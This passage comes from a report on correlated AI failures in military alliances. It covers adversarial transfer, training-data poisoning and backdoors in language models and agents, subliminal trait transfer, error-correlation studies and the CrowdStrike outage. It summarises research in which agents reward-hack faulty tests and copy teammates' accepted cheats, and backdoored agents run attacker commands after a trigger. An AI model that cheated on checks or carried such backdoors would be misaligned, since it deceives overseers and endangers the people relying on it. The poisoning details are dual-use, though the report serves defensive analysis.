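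Sharing only a model architecture seems to be the least dangerous kind of sharing. The speech researchers tried their inaudible attacks on three versions of one program, Demucs, and no attack made for one version worked on another, although the versions had similar training data. Choosing a different architecture can still help. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tested attacks that fooled a convolutional network nearly every time. The best of these attacks succeeded an average of 13 per cent of the time on five transformers. *The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains* (2023) found that attacks made on other architectures transferred to transformers 56.7 per cent less often than average.

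The ranking of the kinds of sharing below shared weights is tentative, because these experiments used different tasks and attacks, and several kinds of sharing usually occur together. *Who is Real Bob?* (2019) came closest to separating their effects, in tests on systems that identify people by voice. Most attacks transferred between 34 and 68 per cent of the time, and the rate fell as the systems became less alike, including when they differed in their training data. An ally that cannot afford a new architecture may therefore still gain some protection by training on its own recordings.

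## Experiments with poisoned data and inherited behaviour

Poisoned data, unlike a hostile input, plants a fault in a model before the allies receive it, and every product they build on that model may inherit the fault. How likely this is depends on how much poisoned data an attacker needs and how much of the fault remains after each ally's own training.

### How much poison a model needs

Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities found that the number of poisoned documents in a model's training data matters far more than their share of it (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). In their experiments, 250 documents were enough to poison every size of model they trained. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the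 data, such as 0.1 per cent, which for a large model means an enormous amount of text.

The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the larger ones learned from proportionally more text. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text. Each contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. Across 72 models, 100 documents were not enough, but 250 reliably taught a model to write gibberish after the trigger and normally otherwise. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text.

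The team found the same pattern when it poisoned fine-tuning data. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

If this holds for military data, pooling does not dilute poison. Suppose five allies each hold a collection of intercepted documents, and each collection has a one-in-ten chance of containing enough poison for a backdoor. If each ally trains only on its own collection, the expected number of backdoored models is 0.5. If they pool the documents, there is a 41 per cent chance that the pool contains enough poison to backdoor all five models. Pooling therefore quadruples the expected number to about 2, whereas sharing a model in the earlier examples left the average number of random mistakes unchanged.

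The figure of 250 applies to a very simple behaviour that any staff officer would notice. Souly and colleagues did not establish how much poisoned data a subtler backdoor needs, or whether theirs would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), 250 poisoned examples in a fine-tuning set of about 30,000 did not pass on misaligned behaviour from another model. Using 750 to 3,000 examples passed it on only weakly, and not in every run.

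An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated posting comments on public web pages to estimate how often this would succeed. Only 3.4 per cent of pages had comment sections, and the filters that developers use to clean web text removed most of those pages. About 0.13 per cent of attempts would reach the training data, so placing 250 documents would take attempts on nearly 200,000 pages, which the researchers consider feasible with automated posting. Attackers could not post comments in a classified archive, but the base model beneath a military product was probably trained on a large amount of web text.

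### Backdoors that outlast clean training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a more dangerous backdoor survives the whole process of building an agent. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. The team trained models of up to 4 billion weights on web text, 0.1 per cent of which was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer.

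The result depended heavily on the trigger. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path in the user's own request, 92.7 per cent of requests led the largest agent to issue the malicious command at least once in 32 tries. A success rate of about 8 per cent per try would be enough to produce that figure. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols planted in material the agent read, the figure was 10.5 per cent. Without a trigger, the command almost never appeared, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

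The attack used roughly half a million poisoned documents. In a single training run with 2,500, ten times the number that produced gibberish, the rare trigger worked on only 1.4 per cent of requests. A backdoor that makes an agent act therefore seems to need far more poisoned documents than one that makes a model produce gibberish. But success rose steeply with model size, from 13 per cent for the smallest model to 92.7 per cent for the largest with the file-path trigger. Military products will probably use much larger models than these.

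Most allies will start from a finished model and fine-tune it. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave three coding models a backdoor that worked every time, then trained them on clean programming tasks. Fine-tuning cut the backdoor's success rate to between 7 and 20 per cent, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, then barely changed it. A backdoor the team had hardened against clean training still worked 76 per cent of the time on one model.

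Backdoors survived further training in other experiments too. The backdoor in *MetaBackdoor* (2026) still worked about 40 per cent of the time after its model was trained on the unrelated task of sorting news articles. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned backdoored models on clean examples of web browsing and airline customer service, and the attack remained effective. An ally therefore can't assume that its own fine-tuning has removed a backdoor from a model.

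Partly removing a backdoor can make it unlikely that all allies fail together while leaving a high chance that at least one does. Suppose five allies separately fine-tune the same backdoored model, and the backdoor then works one time in five in each version, independently of the others. If an enemy shows the trigger to all five, the chance that the backdoor works in every version is about 3 in 10,000, but the chance that it works in at least one is 67 per cent. The enemy would be very unlikely to blind the whole coalition at once, but would have a good chance of stealing a shared password, because that requires only one ally to fail.

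Less dramatic habits can persist too. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), good or bad tendencies that models learned in their first stage of training persisted through the later training that made them assistants. Further training on multiple-choice questions and Python programs left the level of misalignment roughly unchanged. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus, and found that it faded more. After fine-tuning, about 40 per cent of the effect remained in their smallest model and under 15 per cent in larger ones, whereas Hu and colleagues' backdoor was stronger in larger models. The two teams planted very different behaviours, so neither trend can reliably predict the other.

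### Finding and removing an inherited fault

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) explains that fine-tuning starts from the parent model's weights, so adapted versions inherit the parent's weaknesses, but new weaknesses in an adapted version don't pass back to the parent. If the Dutch introduce a flaw into their own version of a common model, the Danish version doesn't inherit it. But an ally may not know what its model descends from, because the websites where developers publish models don't require them to name the parent and can't check the answer.

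Ordinary acceptance tests do little to help detect poisoned models. *SilentCall* (2026) compared poisoned models with cleanly fine-tuned ones on four tests of safety and factual accuracy, and the scores did not reliably distinguish them. On one test, the difference for an 8-billion-parameter model was within 0.3 points. These tests measure average behaviour and are not designed to activate a trigger. Detectors that looked for the conditional behaviour did better.

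An ally that suspects a backdoor can try to remove it without knowing the trigger. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) added a second backdoor of their own and then trained the model to ignore it. Across 115 experiments, adding the second backdoor erased about 56 per cent of the original ones, and training the model to ignore it erased almost all the rest. The first step was less effective against backdoors that an attacker had installed in groups.

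This is fairly good news for a coalition, because if one ally discovers a trigger, the others can test their versions for it the same day, provided they know they share a base model. However, Huang and colleagues experimented on only one small model, and traces of the original backdoor remained inside it after its behaviour returned to normal.

### Traits that travel in harmless data

Developers often train one model on text written by another because it is cheaper than paying people for examples. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues reported that such training can pass on traits the text never mentions.

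*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

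In the original experiments, the trait passed on when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues explain this by the models' weights. A liking for cats slightly changes the teacher's weights or their effect, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. When a student with the same starting weights learns to imitate those numbers, its weights move in a similar direction, which also brings it closer to liking cats. Training on the same numbers moves a student with different starting weights towards something else.

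Later work extended the finding to more worrying traits, again using a teacher and student with the same base model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher a backdoor that made it answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's numbers answered in French on 23.5 per cent of such prompts, and never when the name was a man's. In another experiment, the teacher tended to cheat at computer chess, for instance by overwriting the record of the board. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the same model before training.

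Researchers disagree about whether transfer requires a shared base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer between small models that had different starting weights, training text and architectures. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a little transfer from Qwen to Llama, while *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports none between Qwen and OLMo in either direction.

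| Study | Same base model | Different base models |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Clear transfer in 97% of runs, with a typical gain of 35 percentage points | Clear transfer in 14% of runs, with a typical gain of 2.5 points |
| *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* | Student names cats in 57–80% of answers | Student names cats in a few per cent of answers |
| *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* | Transfer of some traits | No transfer |

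All three are consistent with a large effect within one family of models and a small or absent one outside it. The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it usually disappeared when the system prompt differed from the one used in training. It also disappeared when they retrained all of a model's weights instead of just a small add-on, although Tang and colleagues did find it with full retraining.

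Whether two allies' models share a base model affects how well the allies can screen the data they exchange. Suppose Britain fine-tunes a logistics assistant that has learned to hide shortages, and sends Australia 100,000 practice reports that the assistant wrote. Australian reviewers delete every report that conceals a shortage, then use the rest to train their own assistant. If the two assistants have different base models, this filtering is probably a reasonable precaution. If they have the same one, training on the remaining reports might still pass on the habit, and reviewers could not detect it by reading them. The recipient should therefore check which model wrote the data before reviewing its contents.

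Using a different base model from an ally's is not a complete defence against poisoned data. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) reports that poisoning through ordinary text works across model families and survives paraphrasing. The risk is simpler to reason about when allies exchange the models themselves, because the recipient gets all the sender's weights and any behaviour stored in them.

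### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other while they work, with no further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to report a task they could not complete. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault.

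When working alone, 7 per cent of agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated. Vaid then put these agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. There, 94 per cent of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. The effect was weaker in some other models, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

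Even after a reviewing agent rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34 per cent of the agents that then saw them cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent. Vaid suggests that agents copy cheats because they treat the word "accepted" as permission and because the cheat itself shows a method that passes. Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they came early. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents copied a cheat that carried no label, but 82 per cent copied one that the system had accepted.

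Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work. One planted cheat was enough to make cheating spread, and 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat carried the habit to a new problem within the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, most of the effect disappeared.

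In a coalition, the shared record might be a log in which each nation's agent enters its fuel stocks and a program accepts any entry whose totals match. If one agent alters a figure to make its totals match, the program accepts the entry, and the other nations' agents learn to get entries through the same way. Because the habit spreads through the log, it can pass between interoperable agents that run different models. The choice of model still affects how far it spreads. A few agents that report the fault instead of copying it might stop the spread, but every agent in Vaid's networks ran the same model, so the experiment did not test how well a mixture would resist. All the tasks were also programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them.

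### What different models do in a crisis

Planning assistants could share a habit that comes from how all developers train language models. Researchers can test for this by giving several models the same decisions in simulated crises. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put frontier models through simulated nuclear crises and scored their choices on a scale where the first use of tactical nuclear weapons was 450 and full strategic nuclear war was the maximum, 1,000.

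All of the models made nuclear threats, but they differed greatly in their willingness to carry them out. Full strategic war was rare. In two cases GPT-5.2 chose levels of 950 and 725, and a random element in the simulation raised both to 1,000. No model chose even a symbolic concession when it was losing. When models de-escalated, they became less aggressive but made no concessions.

The models show some sign of a shared leaning against concessions, though not towards nuclear war itself. Three allied staffs with three different assistants might well get conflicting advice about using a weapon, and the conflict would alert them to the danger. But all three assistants might fail to suggest a face-saving retreat, and the staffs would not notice the omission. *AI Arms and Influence* suggests that training may make models able to escalate but not to give in, or that the models treat any concession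 as a ruinous loss of reputation. The rules of the simulation could also have made concessions unattractive, in which case the shared behaviour would reveal little about the models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of test to arms control, where an adviser that never proposes a concession would be of little use.

A model that plays a head of government in a game has a very different role from one that drafts options for a general. The model will presumably write a list of concessions if the general asks for one, so the risk is that some staffs will not think to ask.

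### The case against commercial base models

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that building on commercial base models gives enemies more ways to attack military systems. An enemy can poison the web text that such a model learns from. It can also recruit or deceive the many people who label data and score answers during training, or publish a model with a backdoor and wait for someone to adopt it. Military engineers normally require traceability, a record of where every part of a system came from, and commercial developers can't supply one for billions of web pages. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that it may be necessary to keep military AI separate from commercial models.

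The later experiments support much of this. Poisoned web text can affect an agent's actions even after clean training, and fine-tuning on trusted data does not reliably remove the effect. But they go too far when they write that researchers can always construct attacks that transfer across all existing base models. Measured transfer rates vary enormously, and some attacks made on small models failed completely against GPT-5.

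Their remedy is also open to objections. Hu and colleagues accept that nobody can guarantee clean training data, and they recommend checking an agent's actions before it takes them. A program that blocks unapproved downloads would stop their backdoor whatever the trigger, and an ally could install it without replacing the model. This works for computer commands but less well for a false identification or a slanted summary, which looks like any other output. A force that gives up commercial models may also have to fight with worse ones. Khlaaf and colleagues themselves recommend finding out whether purely military models can be built and would be more accurate, and they concede that such models would still make mistakes and leak training data.

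Applying these experiments to fielded systems remains an inference. For one act of poisoning to harm several allies, the poisoned data has to enter a base model they all use, its effect has to survive training by both the developer and the allies, and the trigger has to appear in the allies' operations. Laboratories have shown that the effect can survive further training, mostly in models far smaller than the best commercial ones. Procurement records do not show whether allies use the same base model. The trigger is the easiest of these conditions for an enemy to arrange, by painting it on a vehicle or putting it in a document that the enemy expects the allies to capture.

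Separating military from commercial AI could even increase the risk of correlated failure. Few allies could afford to train a large base model alone, so they would probably build one together. Its data would be easier to trace and harder for an outsider to poison. But every ally's products would be built on that one model, so an insider who corrupted it would affect them all.

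## Measurements of how often AI models make the same mistakes

An alliance that buys models from several companies, as the Pentagon now does from eight, avoids shared mistakes only if those models err on different inputs. Researchers test this by giving many models the same questions and counting how often two models both get a question wrong or choose the same wrong answer. Most of these tests have found substantial overlap, though researchers disagree about how much of it comes from the models and how much from the questions.

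### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions, using answers from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. They counted only the questions that both models got wrong, since two accurate models will agree on most questions by being right. The average pair chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time. Models that picked wrong options at random would have agreed 13 per cent of the time, because most of the questions had ten options. On a second leaderboard, Stanford University's Helm, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each, and the average pair agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance.

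Models from different companies were only slightly less likely to make the same mistakes. After Kim and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often on Hugging Face and 2.2 points more often on Helm. A shared model architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. The team couldn't test this on Helm, where many developers keep their designs secret.

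The mistakes of more accurate models were also more similar. When both models in a pair were one standard deviation more accurate than average (roughly the top sixth), their agreement was about 5 points higher on Hugging Face and more than 13 points higher on Helm. The Helm increase is six times the effect of coming from the same company. If allies buy excellent models from different companies, the models' mistakes may therefore be less independent than if they buy mediocre ones.

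Two of the models on Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between the two models. A ministry that bought both as a precaution against shared errors would have gained almost nothing, and it could have learned this before buying by testing them on the same questions.

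The same team simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 per cent if the firms had ranked people at random. An applicant rejected by every firm resembles a drone missed by every ally, but the comparison with random ranking exaggerates shared error, because models should agree about applicants who don't suit the job. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks and found that the models were similar but rarely all failed the same person.

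### A measure that corrects for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached much the same conclusion with a different measure, which they call CAPA. It covers all the questions, including those that the models get right, so it has to remove the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

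The same raw agreement is much stronger evidence of similarity in weak models than in accurate ones, because accurate models agree more often by chance. If two models each got 90 per cent of four-option questions right independently, they would both be right on 81 per cent and choose the same wrong option on another 0.3 per cent, so their chance agreement would be about 81 per cent. For two models that are each right half the time, it would be only 33 per cent. If each pair actually agrees on 90 per cent of the questions, CAPA is 0.46 for the accurate pair and 0.85 for the weaker pair.

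CAPA also uses the probability that a model assigns to each option, not only its top choice. If one model gives two options probabilities of 51% and 49%, and another gives them 49% and 51%, CAPA therefore treats the models as nearly alike, even though their top choices differ.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models further trained to follow instructions.

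They also found that a model used as a judge gives higher marks to models that make mistakes similar to its own. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked a smaller Qwen model as 71 per cent correct and a Llama model as 67 per cent correct, although the Llama model was more accurate. If a Dutch staff used its own model to check a German model's reports, it would probably miss the errors both models tend to make.

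### Copies and mixtures of forecasting models

In a prediction market, traders bet on the answer to a question, and the price serves as the group's estimate. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested a market of ten copies of a small Llama model on questions with two possible answers. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so by the effective-number formula the ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than a single copy (70.2 per cent), and using 40 copies didn't help.

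Mixing models helped somewhat. The team compared small models from four developers and found an average error correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.40 would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and the team estimated about 2.3 for a mixture of Llama and Qwen. But an alliance would be more likely to have four different models than ten, and four would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the figure above 2.5.

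Giving the copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, cut their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44, nearly as much as mixing models did. In the programming experiments described earlier, different prompts hardly helped, so the benefit may depend on the task.

Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference optimization, the stage of training that rewards a model for answers people prefer. In one family of models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the one with 70 billion weights. If the finding holds for larger models, it could apply to the three staffs' planning assistants described at the start. However, all the questions came from a test of popular misconceptions, which may have raised the correlations.

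AI models' forecasts of real events appear to be even more alike, but the usual way of measuring their errors exaggerates the similarity. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro gives as typical for human forecasters.

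Suppose three models forecast a series of fair coin tosses, and all correctly put the chance of heads at 50 per cent. Each model has an error of −0.5 when the coin lands heads and +0.5 when it lands tails. Their errors are perfectly correlated, although none of them has made a mistake. Wars and elections are also partly unpredictable, so some of the 0.77 correlation must come from that unpredictability.

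Spiro's better evidence is that all three models overestimated the chance that the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. An intelligence staff that asked them how likely an attack was before June might get three estimates that were all too high.

### The dispute over what counts as independence

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that estimates of shared error depend on how analysts define independence and which models and questions they include. Nikhil Garg also co-wrote the study by Kim and colleagues, so he is partly criticizing his own earlier work.

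Two models can make the same mistakes more often than their accuracy suggests, simply because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two allied models each label 100 photographs. Eighty are clear, and both models get all of them right. The other 20 show vehicles under netting, and each model has an even chance of getting each one right, independently of the other. Both models are 90 per cent accurate, so accuracy alone would suggest that they will both be wrong on about one photograph. Because of what Eckhardt and Lee described as the effect of varying difficulty, they will both be wrong on about five.

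A plausible wrong answer has a similar effect on Kim and colleagues' measure, which treats all wrong options as equally likely to be chosen. Suppose that on a ten-option question, one wrong option accounts for 60 per cent of mistakes and the other eight for 5 per cent each. Two models that err independently would then choose the same wrong answer 38 per cent of the time when both are wrong, close to the 42 per cent that Kim and colleagues found.

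Jo and colleagues reanalysed the answers from both leaderboards with item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability together. On Helm, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. On Hugging Face, it shrank, but the models still formed clusters that seemed to follow their developers and families. Jo and colleagues concluded that the Hugging Face models show some monoculture.

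The method can't distinguish a blind spot that every model shares from a hard question, because it infers a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed almost uncorrelated, although they probably have much of their training in common. The correlation appeared only as the team added other companies' models. The same paper proves that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement. The Helm result could therefore mean that the models are independent, or that they are so alike that the method can't detect their similarity.

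*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* adjusts for tempting wrong answers more directly. For each pair of models, it uses the mistakes of all the other models to estimate how attractive each wrong option is, and counts only the agreement beyond what that attractiveness would predict. Here too, the measure would leave out agreement caused by a weakness common to every model, because it can't distinguish that weakness from a tempting answer.

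If five allied models miss a drone, the damage is the same whether they share a flaw or the drone is hard to recognize, but the best remedy depends on the cause. If similar training caused the miss, a model with different training might have caught the drone. But if the drone looks like a bird in any photograph, a sixth vendor's model will miss it too, and the alliance would do better to buy a different sensor.

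### Models released in 2026

Kim and Goel tested models that developers have since replaced. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim tested the newer GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026). Each model had to choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs. The models were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

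Using models from different companies did not make their mistakes more independent in this test. Across six frontier models, the average correlation between two models' mistakes was 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models. Hossain and colleagues then adjusted for difficulty, using the mistakes of small open models to identify hard items, and the correlation among the frontier models barely changed. This suggests that difficulty does not fully explain the correlation, though the adjustment could miss items that are hard only for the best models.

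The errors of frontier models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. This is partly because their error rates are so different that the correlation could not exceed about 0.5 even if the weaker model shared all of the better one's mistakes. Adding five small models to six frontier models still doubled the group's effective number of independent models, from 1.9 to 3.8. An ally's older model might therefore be a useful check on a partner's newer one. But the small models were right only 66 per cent of the time when choosing between two answers, so most of their disagreements with frontier models would be false alarms.

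Hossain and colleagues also doubt that preference training alone explains the correlation. When they further trained three small models with a form of preference training, the correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. Their method differed from the one Begin and colleagues studied, so both findings may be right.

Results from other tests vary. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Kim and Goel found that better models err more alike, but *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports nearly the opposite. Across 62 tasks, the two best models, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of 0.12, while a group of weaker models averaged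 0.90. Better models may therefore err more alike on some tasks but not others.

### Images and sensor data

Models that interpret pictures also make many of the same mistakes. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) had 17 models from eight families answer questions about photographs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families, and Bugaud calculated that the 17 were equivalent to about 2.9 independent voters. On 2.5 per cent of the questions in the main test, the best model was right but the majority outvoted it. All 17 were wrong on only 1.1 per cent. Shared errors of this kind would hurt a coalition that acts on the majority label more than one in which any ally can raise the alarm.

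A model does not always repeat its mistakes exactly. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), models had to follow paths through a picture and list eight colours in order. When two runs of the same model both failed on a picture, they gave the same wrong list in 42 to 74 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Matches would almost never happen by chance, because there are so many possible lists. Still, two allies using the same model could sometimes notice a mistake because their answers differed.

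The closest test to military reconnaissance used a hyperspectral image, which records light in about 200 narrow bands. Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Architectures, One Error*, trained ten very different models to identify land cover in one farming scene. In one training run, all ten mislabelled the same 1,779 pixels, or 4.5 per cent of those tested. In most of these errors, the models mistook one particular type of land cover for another. When the team repeated the training with different random starts, every model mislabelled 1,156 of these pixels every time.

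Faghih and colleagues conclude that the two types of land cover look too alike in the recorded light for any of the models to tell them apart. If an enemy painted a launcher to reflect light like the surrounding crops, switching models might not help detect it, but using radar might. But all ten models learned from the same pixels, so the experiment cannot show whether training them on different data would have helped.

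Researchers often choose test pixels at random from the same scene as the training pixels, so many test pixels lie right next to training pixels. When Faghih and colleagues separated the two sets, the models' average score fell from 0.93 to 0.78. Allies that test their models on pictures from the same flights as the training pictures could make a similar mistake and miss many of the errors their models share.

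For each study, the next table gives the result of the effective-number formula for five allied forces, assuming every pair of their models has the correlation measured in that study.

| Models compared | Correlation of errors | What five would be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues, copies of one small model | 0.70 | 1.3 |
| Begin and colleagues, different small models | 0.40 | 1.9 |
| Spiro, forecasts from three companies' models | 0.77 (partly from unpredictable events) | 1.2 |
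| Hossain and colleagues, three companies' frontier models | 0.56 | 1.5 |
| Bugaud, image models from different families | 0.53 | 1.6 |

### What multiple-choice tests cannot show

Multiple-choice tests can hide cases in which every model fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 52 models 130 multiple-choice science questions, and at least one model got each question right. Chen then took 79 questions from the same test, removed the options and asked models to write their own answers. Every model failed on ten of them (12.7 per cent). Luck probably explains much of the difference. If 52 models guess independently among four options, at least one will almost certainly be right, but nobody can tell which. Five allies guessing this way would all be wrong 24 per cent of the time.

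Models also make similar errors on questions that aren't multiple-choice. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different small models when they estimated quantities. Thirty such estimates were equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones. Errors were not noticeably more similar within a model family than across families.

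Targeting differs from these tests in ways that could make the risk look either too high or too low. A multiple-choice question always includes the right answer, but a model that searches a picture can overlook a launcher or report one that isn't there. On the other hand, every model in a test reads the same words, while allied aircraft rarely have the same view of a target. Exam writers also choose wrong options that look plausible, which makes models choose the same wrong answer more often. An enemy also builds decoys to look plausible, so in this respect an exam may be a better guide to wartime errors than a random set of photographs.

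Intelligence work is even less like a multiple-choice test. An assistant that summarizes intercepted messages can get every stated fact right but omit the most important one, and three assistants could all make the same omission. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that correlated failure can look exactly like genuine agreement to the people overseeing a system. All the measurements above avoid this problem by using questions with known answers, but an analyst assessing an enemy's intentions has no known answer to check against. Analysts could test the models on past crises, but the models may already have learned the outcomes in training. Spiro flagged 27 per cent of the Metaculus questions as likely cases of this.

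## The record of widely shared civilian software

Tests with known answers measure how often AI models err together, but not how much harm a shared error does when thousands of organizations depend on one product. Ordinary software has a long record of such harm. The best-known warning about it, *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), argued that governments should stop relying on a single operating system, Microsoft Windows. The trade association that published the report was not neutral, since it had already attacked Microsoft's dominance during the American antitrust case. It said, however, that the seven security specialists who wrote the report had reached their conclusions independently.

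### The argument against one operating system

The first of the argument's four premises is the dominance of Windows. Geer and colleagues cite one estimate that Windows made up 94 per cent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, and another that its market share was above 97 per cent.

The second premise is that identical systems have identical flaws, so an attacker can write one program and expect it to work almost anywhere. The third is that attacks can spread automatically. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, and the Nimda and Slammer worms spread fast because the computers they reached were mostly of the same kind. Spare computers offer no protection if the worm can reach them too.

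The fourth premise is lock-in, meaning that users can't easily leave. Microsoft tied its applications closely to Windows, and anyone who had to exchange Office documents needed Office. Lock-in explains why a monoculture lasts, but the danger follows from the other three premises alone.

The second premise can hold even when a patch is available. Slammer exploited a flaw six months after a patch for it was released. According to Geer and colleagues, many home users didn't know how to keep up with patches, while operators of critical infrastructure were afraid that a hasty patch would break something. Armed forces have the same reason as those operators to delay patching.

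In this report's terms, Geer and colleagues wanted interoperability without commonality. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry, and that different systems should work together through published standards.

### A worm and a faulty update

Worms had done this kind of damage long before Windows was dominant. Muffett recalls in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage*, a comment on a Microsoft post of the same name, that the Internet Worm of 1988 took out up to 6,000 of the 60,000 machines then connected, or up to 10 per cent. The failure of 19 July 2024 hit a much smaller share, under 1 per cent of Windows machines, but it disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world and involved no attacker.

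The cause was an update to Falcon, a security program from the American company CrowdStrike. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New versions of the program, including its AI models, went first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, though customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Small files describing new methods of attack skipped these stages so that the company could respond quickly to threats.

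One of these small files caused the crash. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a template for detection rules that the company had released in February. The template had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed the mismatch, because the tests and the first rules accepted anything in the last field. The July file contained a rule that checked the 21st value. CrowdStrike's validation software passed the file because it was designed for 21 values. On customers' machines, Falcon tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

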